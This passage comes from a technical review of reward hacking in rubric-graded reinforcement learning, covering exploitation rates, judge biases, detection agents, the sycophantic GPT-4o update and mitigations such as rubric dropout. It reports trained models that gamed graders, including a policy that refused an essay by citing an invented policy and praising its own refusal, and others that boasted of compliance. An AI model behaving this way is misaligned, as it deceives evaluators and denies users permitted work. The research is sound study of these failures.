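$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects}}{\text{weight of all newly credited criteria}}.$$

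If the judge newly credits criteria worth 20 points and the panel unanimously rejects 8 of those points, the rate is 40%. Criteria on which the panel disagrees don't count as rejected, so the true share of undeserved credit is probably higher.

Under the weak judge, the exploitation rate, meaning the share of new credit that the judge gave wrongly, rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. So even when a judge had agreed with the panel on 92% of criteria before training, roughly a fifth of the new credit it gave was wrong. Larger policies did not lower the rate. When the team repeated the weak-judge medical run with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the panel scored their answers higher, but the exploitation rate again started near 39%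 and rose by about 25 points.

The rate can rise partly because the policy is making fewer real improvements. If a policy gains 12 points of deserved credit and 8 of undeserved credit early in training, then 4 and 8 later on, the rate rises from 40% to 67% even though the judge is making no more mistakes than before. Real improvement did stop in the weak medical run, where the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and was 0.36 at step 450. But the number of undeserved credits also grew, so the rate probably rose for both reasons.

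The mistakes were mostly simple ones, in which the judge gave credit for a criterion that the response only partly met, something it left unstated, or content that was only loosely related. Under the grading prompt, a response should have earned credit only if it met every part of a criterion. The mix of mistakes hardly changed during training, so the policies don't seem to have found new ways to exploit the judge. They wrote more of the kinds of answer that it already misgraded. The categories are less certain than the counts, because GPT-5.4, a member of the panel, described the cause of each mistake and a smaller model sorted the descriptions.

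### A stopping signal from the policy itself

Having three leading models check every criterion at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose a measure that needs only the policy, which they call the self-internalisation gap. The policy writes ten answers to each test prompt with the rubric included in its instructions. The developer then calculates how probable those answers are under the same policy with the rubric and without it. If ℓ is the average log-probability per token, x a prompt, C its rubric and y an answer written with the rubric in view, the gap is the average of

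$$\ell(y \mid x) - \ell(y \mid x, C).$$

The gap is normally negative because the answers are more probable when the policy can see the rubric. For example, if the average log-probability is −0.9 without the rubric and −0.6 with it, the gap is −0.3. As the policy learns to cover what rubrics usually ask for, those answers become more probable without the rubric, and the gap moves towards zero.

The gap followed the panel's score closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97 within each run. Under the weak judge, the gap peaked in mid-training and then stalled or reversed, but the training score showed no such change. In the medical runs with the weak judge, across all three policy sizes, a developer who stopped at the gap's peak would have lost less than 0.2 points out of 100 on the panel's score, while one who chose the checkpoint with the highest training score would have lost up to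 1.8. By this measure, the main benefit of stopping early would have been shorter computing time, with only a small gain in quality.

In the same test, the untrained model scored 0.75 with the panel when its instructions included the rubric. This was about twice the best score that the weak-judge policy reached without seeing the rubric. The model could already write most of what the rubrics required, so training may largely have taught it to guess what they contained.

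A policy that learns a bad rubric also closes the gap, so the measure can't reveal faults in the rubric. Under the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the end of training and the panel's score with the rubric rose, but the same panel gave a different verdict when it judged without the rubric.

### A strong judge and an incomplete rubric

For this second test, Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to 500 medical prompts from the original model and from the final checkpoint of the strong-judge run. The panel of three models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it judged the answers overall, without the rubric. Neither comparison ended in a tie on 432 prompts. On 304 of these, the panel preferred the trained model when using the rubric and the original when judging overall.

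The panel also rated each answer from 1 to 7 without the rubric.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average answer had grown from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. A stronger judge reduced the damage but did not prevent it. In a comparison of all four runs, the overall rating in medicine fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 points with the weak judge and 0.31 with the strong one.

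The size of the decline depends partly on the instructions for judging without a rubric. These included conciseness among the five qualities to rate, and required a long list with several errors to score below a shorter, accurate answer. Both standards are sensible for medical advice, but they penalise the kind of answer that the rubrics encouraged. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out that a fixed bias in a reference judge cannot make its scores fall while the training score rises. That is true if the error is constant, but a judge that penalises length too heavily would mark the policy down further as its answers grew longer. Blind comparisons by doctors and patients would help to show how much worse the answers actually were.

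One possible cause is what the rubrics reward. Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to classify 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting. Only 8.6% was for avoiding something or for being correct. Rubrics tend to have this imbalance because a physician can list what a good answer contains but can't foresee all the ways an answer might mislead.

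During training, the share of criteria the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for those that required including something, but fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the other criteria. The largest gain was on safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. Disclaimers are easy to add to any medical answer. For the parent with the feverish toddler, advice to consult a professional would raise the score even if the parent had already spoken to one.

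This evidence is correlational. When answers to the same prompt met more of the criteria for including something, they also tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20). The proportion of claims that were false was almost uncorrelated with meeting these criteria (−0.01), so the extra errors may have come from making more claims overall. The team did not retrain the policy on better-balanced rubrics, so the evidence does not establish that the imbalance caused the decline.

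Mahmoud and colleagues find some support for their explanation in HealthBench. Its rubrics give only 76.1% of their weight to including things, and the trained model's overall rating fell only slightly on its questions. The support is weak, because the model never trained on these rubrics and the judges who gave the rating didn't see them. A difference between the two sets of questions more likely explains why the rating fell so little.

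### Answers that fooled the reference judge too

Mahmoud and colleagues could detect the weak judge's mistakes because the panel did not share most of them. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found a case in which the reference judge did not provide this protection. Following Gao and colleagues' design, they had a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, score answers from 0 to 9 as the reference judge. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce those scores, then used them to reward policies for up to 1,200 steps of GRPO.

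Some of the small judges gave a score directly. Others wrote out their reasoning first, having been trained to imitate the reference judge's reasoning. The table shows each judge's agreement with the reference judge on a fixed sample (100 is perfect, 0 is chance) and what happened to the reference score of policies trained with that judge.

| Training judge | Agreement | Reference score late in training |
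|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell |
| The same, with rubrics from the reference judge | 89.7 | Fell |
| 8 billion, reasoning, never shown the reference judge's reasoning | 86.0 | Fell |
| 4 billion, reasoning, imitated the reference judge | 85.9 | Rose |
| 8 billion, reasoning, imitated the reference judge | 89.3 | Rose |

Agreement did not show which judges would work, since one of the two that did had the lowest agreement in the table. Policies trained with judges that didn't reason followed the pattern in Gao's laws. The training score climbed to the maximum of 9 in most runs, while the reference score rose and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall, but neither they nor a KL penalty prevented it.

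On these figures, a developer would have chosen a reasoning judge that imitated the reference. But when Liu and colleagues read the answers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, they found that it had stopped helping users. Asked for a 350-word essay on habits that lead to success, it refused, saying that platform policy forbade essays. It then added a line that made the response look finished, a note praising the refusal, and an invented policy that banned exactly what the user had asked for. The reference judge treated the invented policy as real and gave the answer 9 out of 9. The team found the same strategy throughout the more than 100 answers they inspected.

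The reference score had improved slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then risen sharply, presumably when the policy found this strategy. The judge's prompt already contained rules against such tricks, which the team had added after seeing similar answers in early experiments. Adding rules against this particular pattern made no difference. The answers are addressed directly to the grader, but this need not be a sign of reward-seeking, because training reinforces any text that raises the score, whatever the model believes about its grader.

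The refusals also scored well on creative writing in Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark. It differs from the training set-up in its prompts, its judge (GPT-4.1) and its method, which compares each answer with one from a baseline model. The Llama policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of DeepSeek-R1 at 89.2% and Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%, but only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts. A second Llama policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts. It had learned to add invented requirements to the user's request, which its own answer met and the rival answer did not. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as the user's real wishes.

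By imitating the reference judge's reasoning, the small judge may have picked up its blind spots along with its standards, so that the same responses fooled both. This would explain why reasoning judges trained without the reference judge's reasoning led to an ordinary collapse. It would not explain the success against GPT-4.1, but gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 both come from OpenAI and may share weaknesses. The experiment does not show whether a judge from another company would have given the refusals high marks.

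A high score on a model-graded benchmark is weak evidence until someone has read the answers. Held-out prompts, a much larger reference judge and a second benchmark all gave misleading results here, but a person would have seen the problem by reading the response to a single essay request. Simple automated checks, such as counting refusals at each checkpoint or testing whether a 350-word essay contained 350 words of essay, would also have shown a sharp change when the reference score rose rapidly. The risk is probably greatest for models trained against LLM judges, because a model that has had no chance to learn what such judges accept is less likely to produce these answers by accident.

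### Planting a bias in the judge

In an ordinary run, nobody knows which of a judge's biases the policy will find, or when. Wang and colleagues built CHERRL, a test environment in which they choose the bias themselves. One judge scores each response against the rubric. A second judge looks only for a planted feature and adds a bonus when it is present, so that

$$r_{\text{biased}} = r_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b,$$

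where b is 1 if the response has the feature and 0 otherwise. Training uses the biased reward, while the team records the clean one separately.

Researchers trained a small policy, Qwen3-4B, on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks. For each dataset, they planted one of four features in each run: certain words or phrases, a warm closing tone, a response's praise of itself, or a strict format. In six of the eight runs, the policy learned to produce the feature while the clean score levelled off or fell. It did not learn the warm tone on VerInstruct or the format on HealthBench, perhaps because such answers were too rare there for training to reinforce.

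To find when hacking began, the team tracked two quantities at every step: the average gap between the biased and clean rewards, and how often the feature appeared among responses with a biased reward of at least 0.99. They defined the onset as the first step at which both exceeded a threshold. Because any threshold is arbitrary, they tried 12 combinations of thresholds and took the step that came up most often, with the earliest and latest as a range.

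The odds ratio in the next table compares how common the feature was among successful and unsuccessful responses in the first 60 steps, before any hacking. A value above 1 means the feature was more common in successful responses. The last column gives the estimate made by a detection agent that could not see the clean reward.

| Task and planted feature | Onset (range) | Odds ratio | Agent's estimate |
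|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, tone | 68 (68–79) | 1.02 | 75 |
| HealthBench, words | 91 (91–95) | 0.91 | 86 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 0.57 | 454 |
| VerInstruct, words | 116 (115–161) | 1.09 | 132 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 (301–443) | 0.86 | 383 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 0.53 | 482 |

Within each task, the policy found a feature sooner when that feature appeared more often in good answers. Many helpful medical answers close with a phrase such as "feel free to ask", so training first reinforces the phrase along with the help, and then the bonus for the phrase reinforces it further. Three runs per task are too few to prove the rule, but they suggest checking first for biases toward features that are already common in good answers, since a policy is likely to exploit those early.

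The onset marks when the feature became common, which may differ from when quality started to fall. The gap between the two rewards is half the share of responses with the feature, so a threshold of 0.10 means that 20% of responses have it, whether or not the clean score has dropped. By the end, training without a planted bias had raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus had lowered it to 36.1. On Arena-Hard, however, the policy that had learned self-praise on VerInstruct scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the policy trained without a bias. Like the refusals, self-praise seems to have earned higher scores from a judge that had no planted bonus.

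The detection agent is a language model that can read prompts, responses, scores and rubrics from any step and run its own calculations. It typically compares early and late responses, guesses what the policy has learned to exploit, measures how common that feature is at several checkpoints, and checks more closely spaced steps where it increases. The best version's estimates fell inside the reference range in four of the six runs and missed it by five and six steps in the other two. General coding agents given the same files missed by a total of 80 to 329 steps over the six runs. A simpler monitor read the policy's reasoning and answers at 16 evenly spaced steps and judged each step separately. It raised no alarm in three of the six runs, and giving it the scores as well did not help. A shortcut such as a friendly closing line looks harmless in any one answer and becomes suspicious only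 when it appears in more and more answers.

The agent cost about five cents per run, so a developer could easily afford to use it during training. Its explanations were less reliable than its dates. In the HealthBench run that rewarded particular words, the best version of the agent reported that the answers were getting longer, though it cited the right phrase as evidence. All six runs contained hacking, so we don't know how often the agent would raise a false alarm on a run without it. Each run had a single planted bias with a visible surface pattern. An error such as giving credit for meeting only half of a two-part criterion leaves no such pattern and would probably be much harder to find.

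### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Over-optimisation of scores given by people has also affected a released product. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account of the causes.

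OpenAI trains its chat models on a weighted mixture of rewards for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. These ratings are informative, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people sometimes favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes in the update, taken together, weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. In a shorter statement earlier the same week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

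Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations and A/B tests generally looked good. The A/B tests gave a small share of users the new model and compared their behaviour and ratings with those of other users. None of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they talked mostly about tone and style. OpenAI weighed these concerns against the test results and released the update.

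*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* article, adds details from interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI had created many versions of the update and narrowed them down by their scores on intelligence and safety. In the A/B tests, users preferred the responses of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back each day when they used it. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said that HH went too far in prolonging conversations and validating users, and set up an internal messaging channel to discuss the problem.

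User approval therefore influenced the update twice, first as part of the reward and then in the choice of which version to release. The A/B tests counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among their measures, so they partly tested whether training had raised the quantity it rewarded. They could show that users liked the answers, but not that users liked them for the wrong reasons. Of OpenAI's checks before the release, only the hands-on testing gave any warning.

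By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the restored version, from late March, was also sycophantic. OpenAI kept it because restoring a checkpoint undoes every effect of later training, and going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding.

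OpenAI then changed its release rules so that behaviour problems, including deception, unreliability and personality, can block a release based on indirect measurements or testers' judgement, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give hands-on testing more weight, and in some cases let volunteers try a model before launch. The new rule on testers' judgement would have stopped this update. We can't tell from one case how well the rule works in general, because that depends on how often testers also feel uneasy about updates that turn out fine.

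The OpenAI case is weaker evidence about the mechanism than the experiments are. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and its account doesn't describe a training run that removed only the feedback reward. The update also combined several changes, including some to how the model used its memory of past conversations. OpenAI found that this memory could make sycophancy worse in some cases.

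OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents a later fault in more detail, explaining why its models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to responses with creature words than to responses to the same tasks without them.

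OpenAI had applied that reward only when the Nerdy personality was switched on, but mentions of goblins increased by nearly the same proportion in training samples without it. Some of the model's responses then became training data for imitation, which strengthened the habit. OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than its predecessor. OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding agent's prompt to stop it from mentioning them.

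## Reducing over-optimisation during training

A developer can try to prevent habits like the goblins by changing the rubric during the run, using a better grader, limiting how far the policy moves or ending the run sooner. None of these reliably prevents over-optimisation, but several delay it.

### Scoring on a random part of the rubric

A rubric that never changes is easier to exploit. If the judge accepts any answer that opens with a bulleted summary as "well-organised", the policy can earn that credit on every prompt throughout training. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues remove a random 30–50% of each rubric's criteria from the reward at every training step, keeping at least three. The policy then earns credit for the summary only on steps where that criterion remains.

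The team trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on RubricHub's medical and science prompts, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the policy's answers to questions from other datasets. The medical questions came from the hardest part of HealthBench, and the science questions came from ResearchQA, a collection of research questions. Without dropout, the largest medical policy's reference score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score for the same answers rose to 72%. The largest science policy's reference score fell more than 21 points from its peak. Late in that run, every answer reached the length limit, and the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists.

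When criteria are randomly dropped from a rubric, the same ones must be dropped for every response to a prompt, because GRPO compares those responses with one another. Suppose a rubric has six equally weighted criteria and two answers meet the same three. If both are graded on the same random half of the rubric (a shared mask), they always tie. If a separate half is drawn for each, one answer might be graded on the three criteria it meets and score 1, and the other on the three it misses and score 0. Training would then favour one of two equally good answers.

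Dropout adds noise, and it adds most to responses that depend on a single criterion. Let wₖ be the weight of criterion k, and δₖ the response's verdict on it (1 or 0) minus the group's average verdict. Before GRPO standardises the scores, the response's lead over its group is the sum of wₖδₖ. If each criterion drops out independently with probability f, the lead has

$$\text{mean}=(1-f)\sum_k w_k\delta_k,\qquad \text{variance}=f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\delta_k^2.$$

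Suppose one response leads by 4 points on a single criterion and another leads by 1 point on each of four. If each criterion is independently dropped with 50% probability, both responses lead by 2 points on average, but the standard deviation is 2 points for the first and 1 for the second. The model should therefore learn single-criterion tricks more slowly than broad improvements. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

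The table gives reference scores in per cent. The late averages cover steps 400 to 600.

| Policy and subject | Peak, no dropout | Peak, 50% dropout | Late average, no dropout | Late average, 30% dropout | Late average, 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 31.2 | 31.5 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 4B, medicine | 27.9 | 28.8 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 19.8 | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
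| 8B, science | 67.5 | 69.8 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, science | 63.2 | 63.4 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, science | 50.3 | 52.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. With 50% dropout, the largest science policy fell 16.4 points from its peak by step 600, compared with 21.5 without dropout. The peaks were nearly the same with and without dropout, so it mainly helps a developer who trains past the peak. Dropout adds almost no computation, because the judge already grades the whole rubric in one call.

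The medical gains are less certain than they look in the table. The largest was 3 points, for the 4B policy at 50% dropout. When the team repeated that run, the second run's late average was 23.1, about the same as the 23.2 without dropout. They ran nearly every other setting only once. The science gains are more convincing because they are larger and appear at all three policy sizes.

Two variations scored lower than no dropout in the 8B medical runs. Removing 60% of the criteria gave a late average of 27.7, possibly because the remaining criteria covered too little of what makes an answer good. POW3R, which gives more weight to the criteria on which a group's responses differ most, gave 27.0, possibly because it concentrates the reward on the criteria that the policy is learning to exploit. Both differences from no dropout are smaller than the 3.1-point gap between the two runs of the repeated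 setting, so they are only weak evidence of harm, but they give no reason to choose either method.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken dropout. If three criteria reward the same thing and each drops out independently on half of steps, all three disappear together on only 12.5% of steps. Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording before training and drops each group as a unit, so the shared reward disappears on 50% of steps. In one medical rubric about an elbow injury in young children, 16 criteria formed only five groups, three of which mostly concerned the child's age.

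Block Dropout beat ordinary dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points in all six combinations of policy size and subject. The largest gain, for the 4B medical policy, comes from the later of two runs of each method. In the earlier runs, ordinary dropout scored 1.1 points higher, so the average gain across both pairs is less than one point.

### Rewriting the rubric as the policy changes

Dropout can't add a criterion that the rubric's author forgot. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about testing for carbon dioxide. The rubric awards 9 points for saying that limewater turns milky. An answer that says this gets full marks whether it adds an irrelevant fact about solubility or the useful point that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide.

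At each training step, the method pairs eight responses from the current policy with eight from an earlier version. A language model, o3-mini, lists how the responses in each pair differ and turns the differences into new criteria. After removing duplicates, the method adds about eight criteria to the human-written rubric, which has ten on average for general prompts. The developer pays for the comparisons and for grading almost twice as many criteria.

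The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in several ways and compared the results.

| Reward | Held-out human rubrics | AlpacaEval win rate | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 55.4 | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 |
| Human rubrics | 61.0 | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 |
| Human rubrics and fixed general requirements | 59.4 | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 |
| Human rubrics and criteria from single responses | 62.9 | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 |
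| Human rubrics and criteria from pairs | 63.2 | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 |

Compared with human rubrics alone, new criteria from pairs raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 8.6 points, but by only 2.4 points after adjusting for length. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from longer answers, which the new criteria were partly meant to discourage. The fixed requirements, which Viswanathan and colleagues used against off-topic answers, lowered the score on human rubrics and did no better than the new criteria on any measure in the table.

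*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) used changing rubrics to train an eight-billion-parameter model that searches the web and writes long reports with citations. GPT-4.1 wrote the initial criteria for most prompts from search results. At every training step, it read all the sampled responses to a prompt and wrote more criteria. Some criteria rewarded useful information that a response had found, and others penalised tricks, such as copying source text word for word to make citations look more accurate. To limit the amount of grading, the team dropped new criteria on which all the responses scored the same and kept those with the widest spread of scores.

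Training with a fixed rubric instead lowered the average benchmark score by up to 2 points, and the gap widened as training went on. This is small compared with the total gain from reinforcement learning, which raised the average from 53.9 to 65.6. The initial rubrics also mattered. In a shorter experiment that started from an average of 54.7, one general rubric for all prompts gave 54.8, rubrics written without search gave 55.6 and rubrics written with search gave 56.7. The method doesn't need a strong grader, since using the small starting model as both rubric writer and judge still gained 4.4 points, compared with 5.7 with the GPT models.

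DR Tulu favours criteria with a wide spread of scores, much like POW3R, which did badly in Yang and colleagues' test. The results may differ because DR Tulu keeps writing new criteria, including penalties for tricks, while POW3R reweights a fixed list.

A rubric writer that sees the policy's responses may start to reward whatever the policy already does. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) guards against this by tying each revision to the original rubric. A revision can clarify a criterion but cannot change what the criterion requires. For example, it can change "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". The method accepts a revision only if it brings the judge closer to a reference panel on held-out responses and passes a separate check of its meaning.

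MetaRubric revises the rubric during training, but the revised wording did not help much by itself. On the accuracy criteria of the hardest HealthBench questions, a four-billion-parameter policy scored 8.8 before training, 10.6 after ordinary GRPO and 13.0 after training with MetaRubric. A new policy trained from the start on MetaRubric's final rubric scored only 9.0. Fan and Yoon suggest that the order of the revisions matters, because each revision addresses the mistakes the policy was making at the time. But they ran each setting only once, and Dr. GRPO, a variant of the training algorithm, scored 13.3 without any rubric revisions.

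With any of these methods, the developer also needs to score every checkpoint on a fixed rubric, because a fall in the training score may only mean that the new criteria are harder.

### Separating the best answers

A rubric can also fail by giving every good answer full marks. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang and colleagues refine rubrics before training to distinguish between answers near the top. GPT-4.1 writes a first rubric, compares the two highest-scoring answers from a pool written by other models, and adds criteria that separate them. It then rescores the pool and repeats the process. In one medical example, two answers tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion requiring urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis.

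The team trained Qwen3-8B-Base on medical prompts with each kind of rubric and compared its answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger model.

| Rubric | Win rate | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| Refined with one pair of good answers | 22.4% | 0.291 |
| Refined with one pair of excellent answers | 26.5% | 0.316 |
| Refined with four pairs of excellent answers | 31.4% | 0.335 |
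| The same, from a wider range of models | 34.4% | 0.351 |

In longer runs, policies trained with the first-draft rubrics, or with rubrics refined using one pair, peaked early and then declined quickly. Policies trained with rubrics refined using four varied pairs also declined, but much later. Even the refined rubrics ranked close answers poorly. On pairs of strong answers, refinement raised their agreement with GPT-4.1's preferences from 40% to 48%, counting ties as wrong. GPT-4.1 also judged the comparisons behind the win rates, so the HealthBench scores are better evidence, though they share the general bias of rubrics towards added content.

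*RubricArmor* (2026) also repairs rubrics before training. Such repairs don't conflict with dropout, so a developer can use both.

### Penalising known tricks

When developers know what trick a policy has learned, they can add a criterion against it. In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 4 Maverick to follow complex instructions and found that it added claims such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers. They added two criteria to every rubric. One required the response to be free of oddities such as long self-evaluations, and the other required its last sentence to be complete.

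The team says that this fully solved the problem in its experiments, and that the tricks returned when it removed the criteria. It gives examples as evidence but doesn't report how often the tricks appeared. These criteria also had an unusually large effect on the reward, because a response earned 1 if it met every criterion and 0 otherwise. A single boast could therefore reduce the reward from 1 to 0. If the reward were a sum of ten equally weighted criteria, the boast would lower it by a tenth, which the policy might recover if the boast led the judge to mark two other criteria as met.

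With all-or-nothing rewards, every response to a hard prompt may score 0, which leaves the policy nothing to learn from. In this experiment, all-or-nothing rewards still averaged 58.1 on the team's benchmark, compared with 53.6 for partial credit. However, the benchmark also passes only responses that meet every criterion, so it favours a policy trained that way. Partial credit did better on instructions carried over from earlier in a conversation, scoring 64.4 compared with 56.4.

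A new criterion helps only if the judge can apply it. The judge in Liu and colleagues' experiment already had rules against such tricks, yet it gave top marks to refusals based on an invented policy. A criterion also covers only the trick its author had in mind, so someone has to keep reading answers to find new ones.

### Stricter and combined graders

Crediting a bad response usually does more damage in training than rejecting a good one, so a developer should generally prefer a strict grader to a lenient one. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) tests this by training a four-billion-parameter policy against deliberately weakened graders while a program computes the true reward for every response. Compared with training on the exact reward, training against a lenient grader lowered the true reward in every repeat of the experiment, and a second lenient grader of a different design lowered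 it more.

To measure the judge's leniency, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 responses that it had credited for meeting a criterion and had GPT-5.5 remove everything that met the criterion, leaving general statements in place. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit 82% of the time, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini 70%. In one case, a judge credited a response for asking where the patient lived when it had only said that guidelines vary by region.

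One remedy is to ask the judge for three scores per criterion: whether the response meets it, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports it. The lowest of the three becomes the score for that criterion. Scores of 0.9, 0 and 0.8 would average 0.57, but the criterion gets 0, so a high first score can't make up for missing content. Dropping the checks on content and evidence lowered the score on the hardest HealthBench questions by 1.2 points.

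The same judge gives all three scores and may make the same mistake in each. Fan and Yoon therefore add a quiz. A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, reads only the policy's response and answers multiple-choice questions about facts the response should contain. For the fever answers, one question might be which symptom calls for urgent care. Fan and Yoon discard questions that the small model can answer without the response. The quiz can detect missing facts, but it doesn't measure whether a worried parent would find the answer clear.

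The whole method beat ordinary GRPO in all 21 of the paper's comparisons. On PubMedQA, a set of medical questions with an answer key, it added 6.0 to 20.4 points. It beat the best alternative training algorithm for each model by only 0.2 to 1.8 points. The gains from better grading and a better algorithm might add up, but the paper doesn't test them together.

A developer can also combine several judges and give credit only when all agree. If three judges each wrongly credit 10% of unmet criteria and their errors are independent, all three will wrongly credit the same unmet criterion only 0.1% of the time. If each also misses 5% of met criteria, the group will miss about 14%, which is usually acceptable. Judges' errors are rarely independent, so the real benefit is smaller. Eisenstein and colleagues found in 2024 that combining several learned reward models likewise reduces reward hacking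 without eliminating it.

Stronger graders also help, but in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments the policy still exploited the stronger judge, and the policy's answers still got worse overall. Stronger graders also cost more. Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs at least 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini, so Yang and colleagues used it only for evaluation.

Training a grader on human verdicts is a cheaper way to improve it. He and colleagues raised their grader's agreement with experts from an F1 score of 0.52 to 0.73, about level with o3-mini, and found the trained grader harder to exploit. But in mathematics, *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that fine-tuning made a small grader easier to exploit. The fine-tuned grader had scored well on a fixed test, but after about 450 training steps its verdicts began to diverge from GPT-4o's, and the policy's accuracy then collapsed. The same grader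 without fine-tuning did not fail this way. A trained grader therefore needs testing on answers from late in a run, when the policy has had time to learn to exploit its weaknesses.

### Limiting how far the policy moves

With a KL penalty of strength β, the policy that maximises the reward minus the penalty is

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

At β = 0.2, training multiplies the probability of a response that scores 1.0 by a factor 2.7 times as large as the factor for a response that scores 0.8. Lowering β to 0.05 raises that ratio to 55.

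Zhang and colleagues use this formula to work out how grading errors affect quality. Suppose quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the grader ranks the worse half of responses correctly but the better half in reverse. Their formulas then give these averages.

| Penalty β | KL divergence | Training score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
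| 0.05 | 2.00 | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| 0.01 | 3.61 | 0.99 | 0.51 |

A penalty β near 0.2 stops the policy close to its best quality. But with a perfect grader, true quality would equal the training score, and the same penalty would hold quality at 0.81 when 0.99 was possible. The developer can't choose β well without knowing how well the grader judges the best responses.

The experimental evidence for KL penalties is weak. A penalty did not prevent the decline in Liu and colleagues' experiments, and it made research plans improve less in Goel and colleagues' experiments. Some recipes use very small penalties, such as the β = 0.001 that *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) compares with no penalty. The table's model predicts almost no protection at that strength, though a real run may end long before the policy reaches the optimum.

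### Stopping at the peak

Stopping early saves computing time and, in Yang and colleagues' runs, preserved more quality than dropout did. The 8B medical policy trained without dropout scored 31.2% at its peak, while the one trained with 50% dropout averaged 30.1% late in training. In science, the figures were 67.5% and 57.4%. Choosing the highest of 30 readings inflates the peak through luck, but not by ten points. The two methods also work together, since dropout reduces the quality lost by stopping a little late.

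Stopping at the first dip in the reference score may end training too soon. In DR Tulu's training, scores on one benchmark of research reports looked flat at first but improved when the run continued. It is safer to save every checkpoint, wait until the reference score has stayed below its peak for several evaluations, and then compare the best checkpoint with its neighbours on new prompts.

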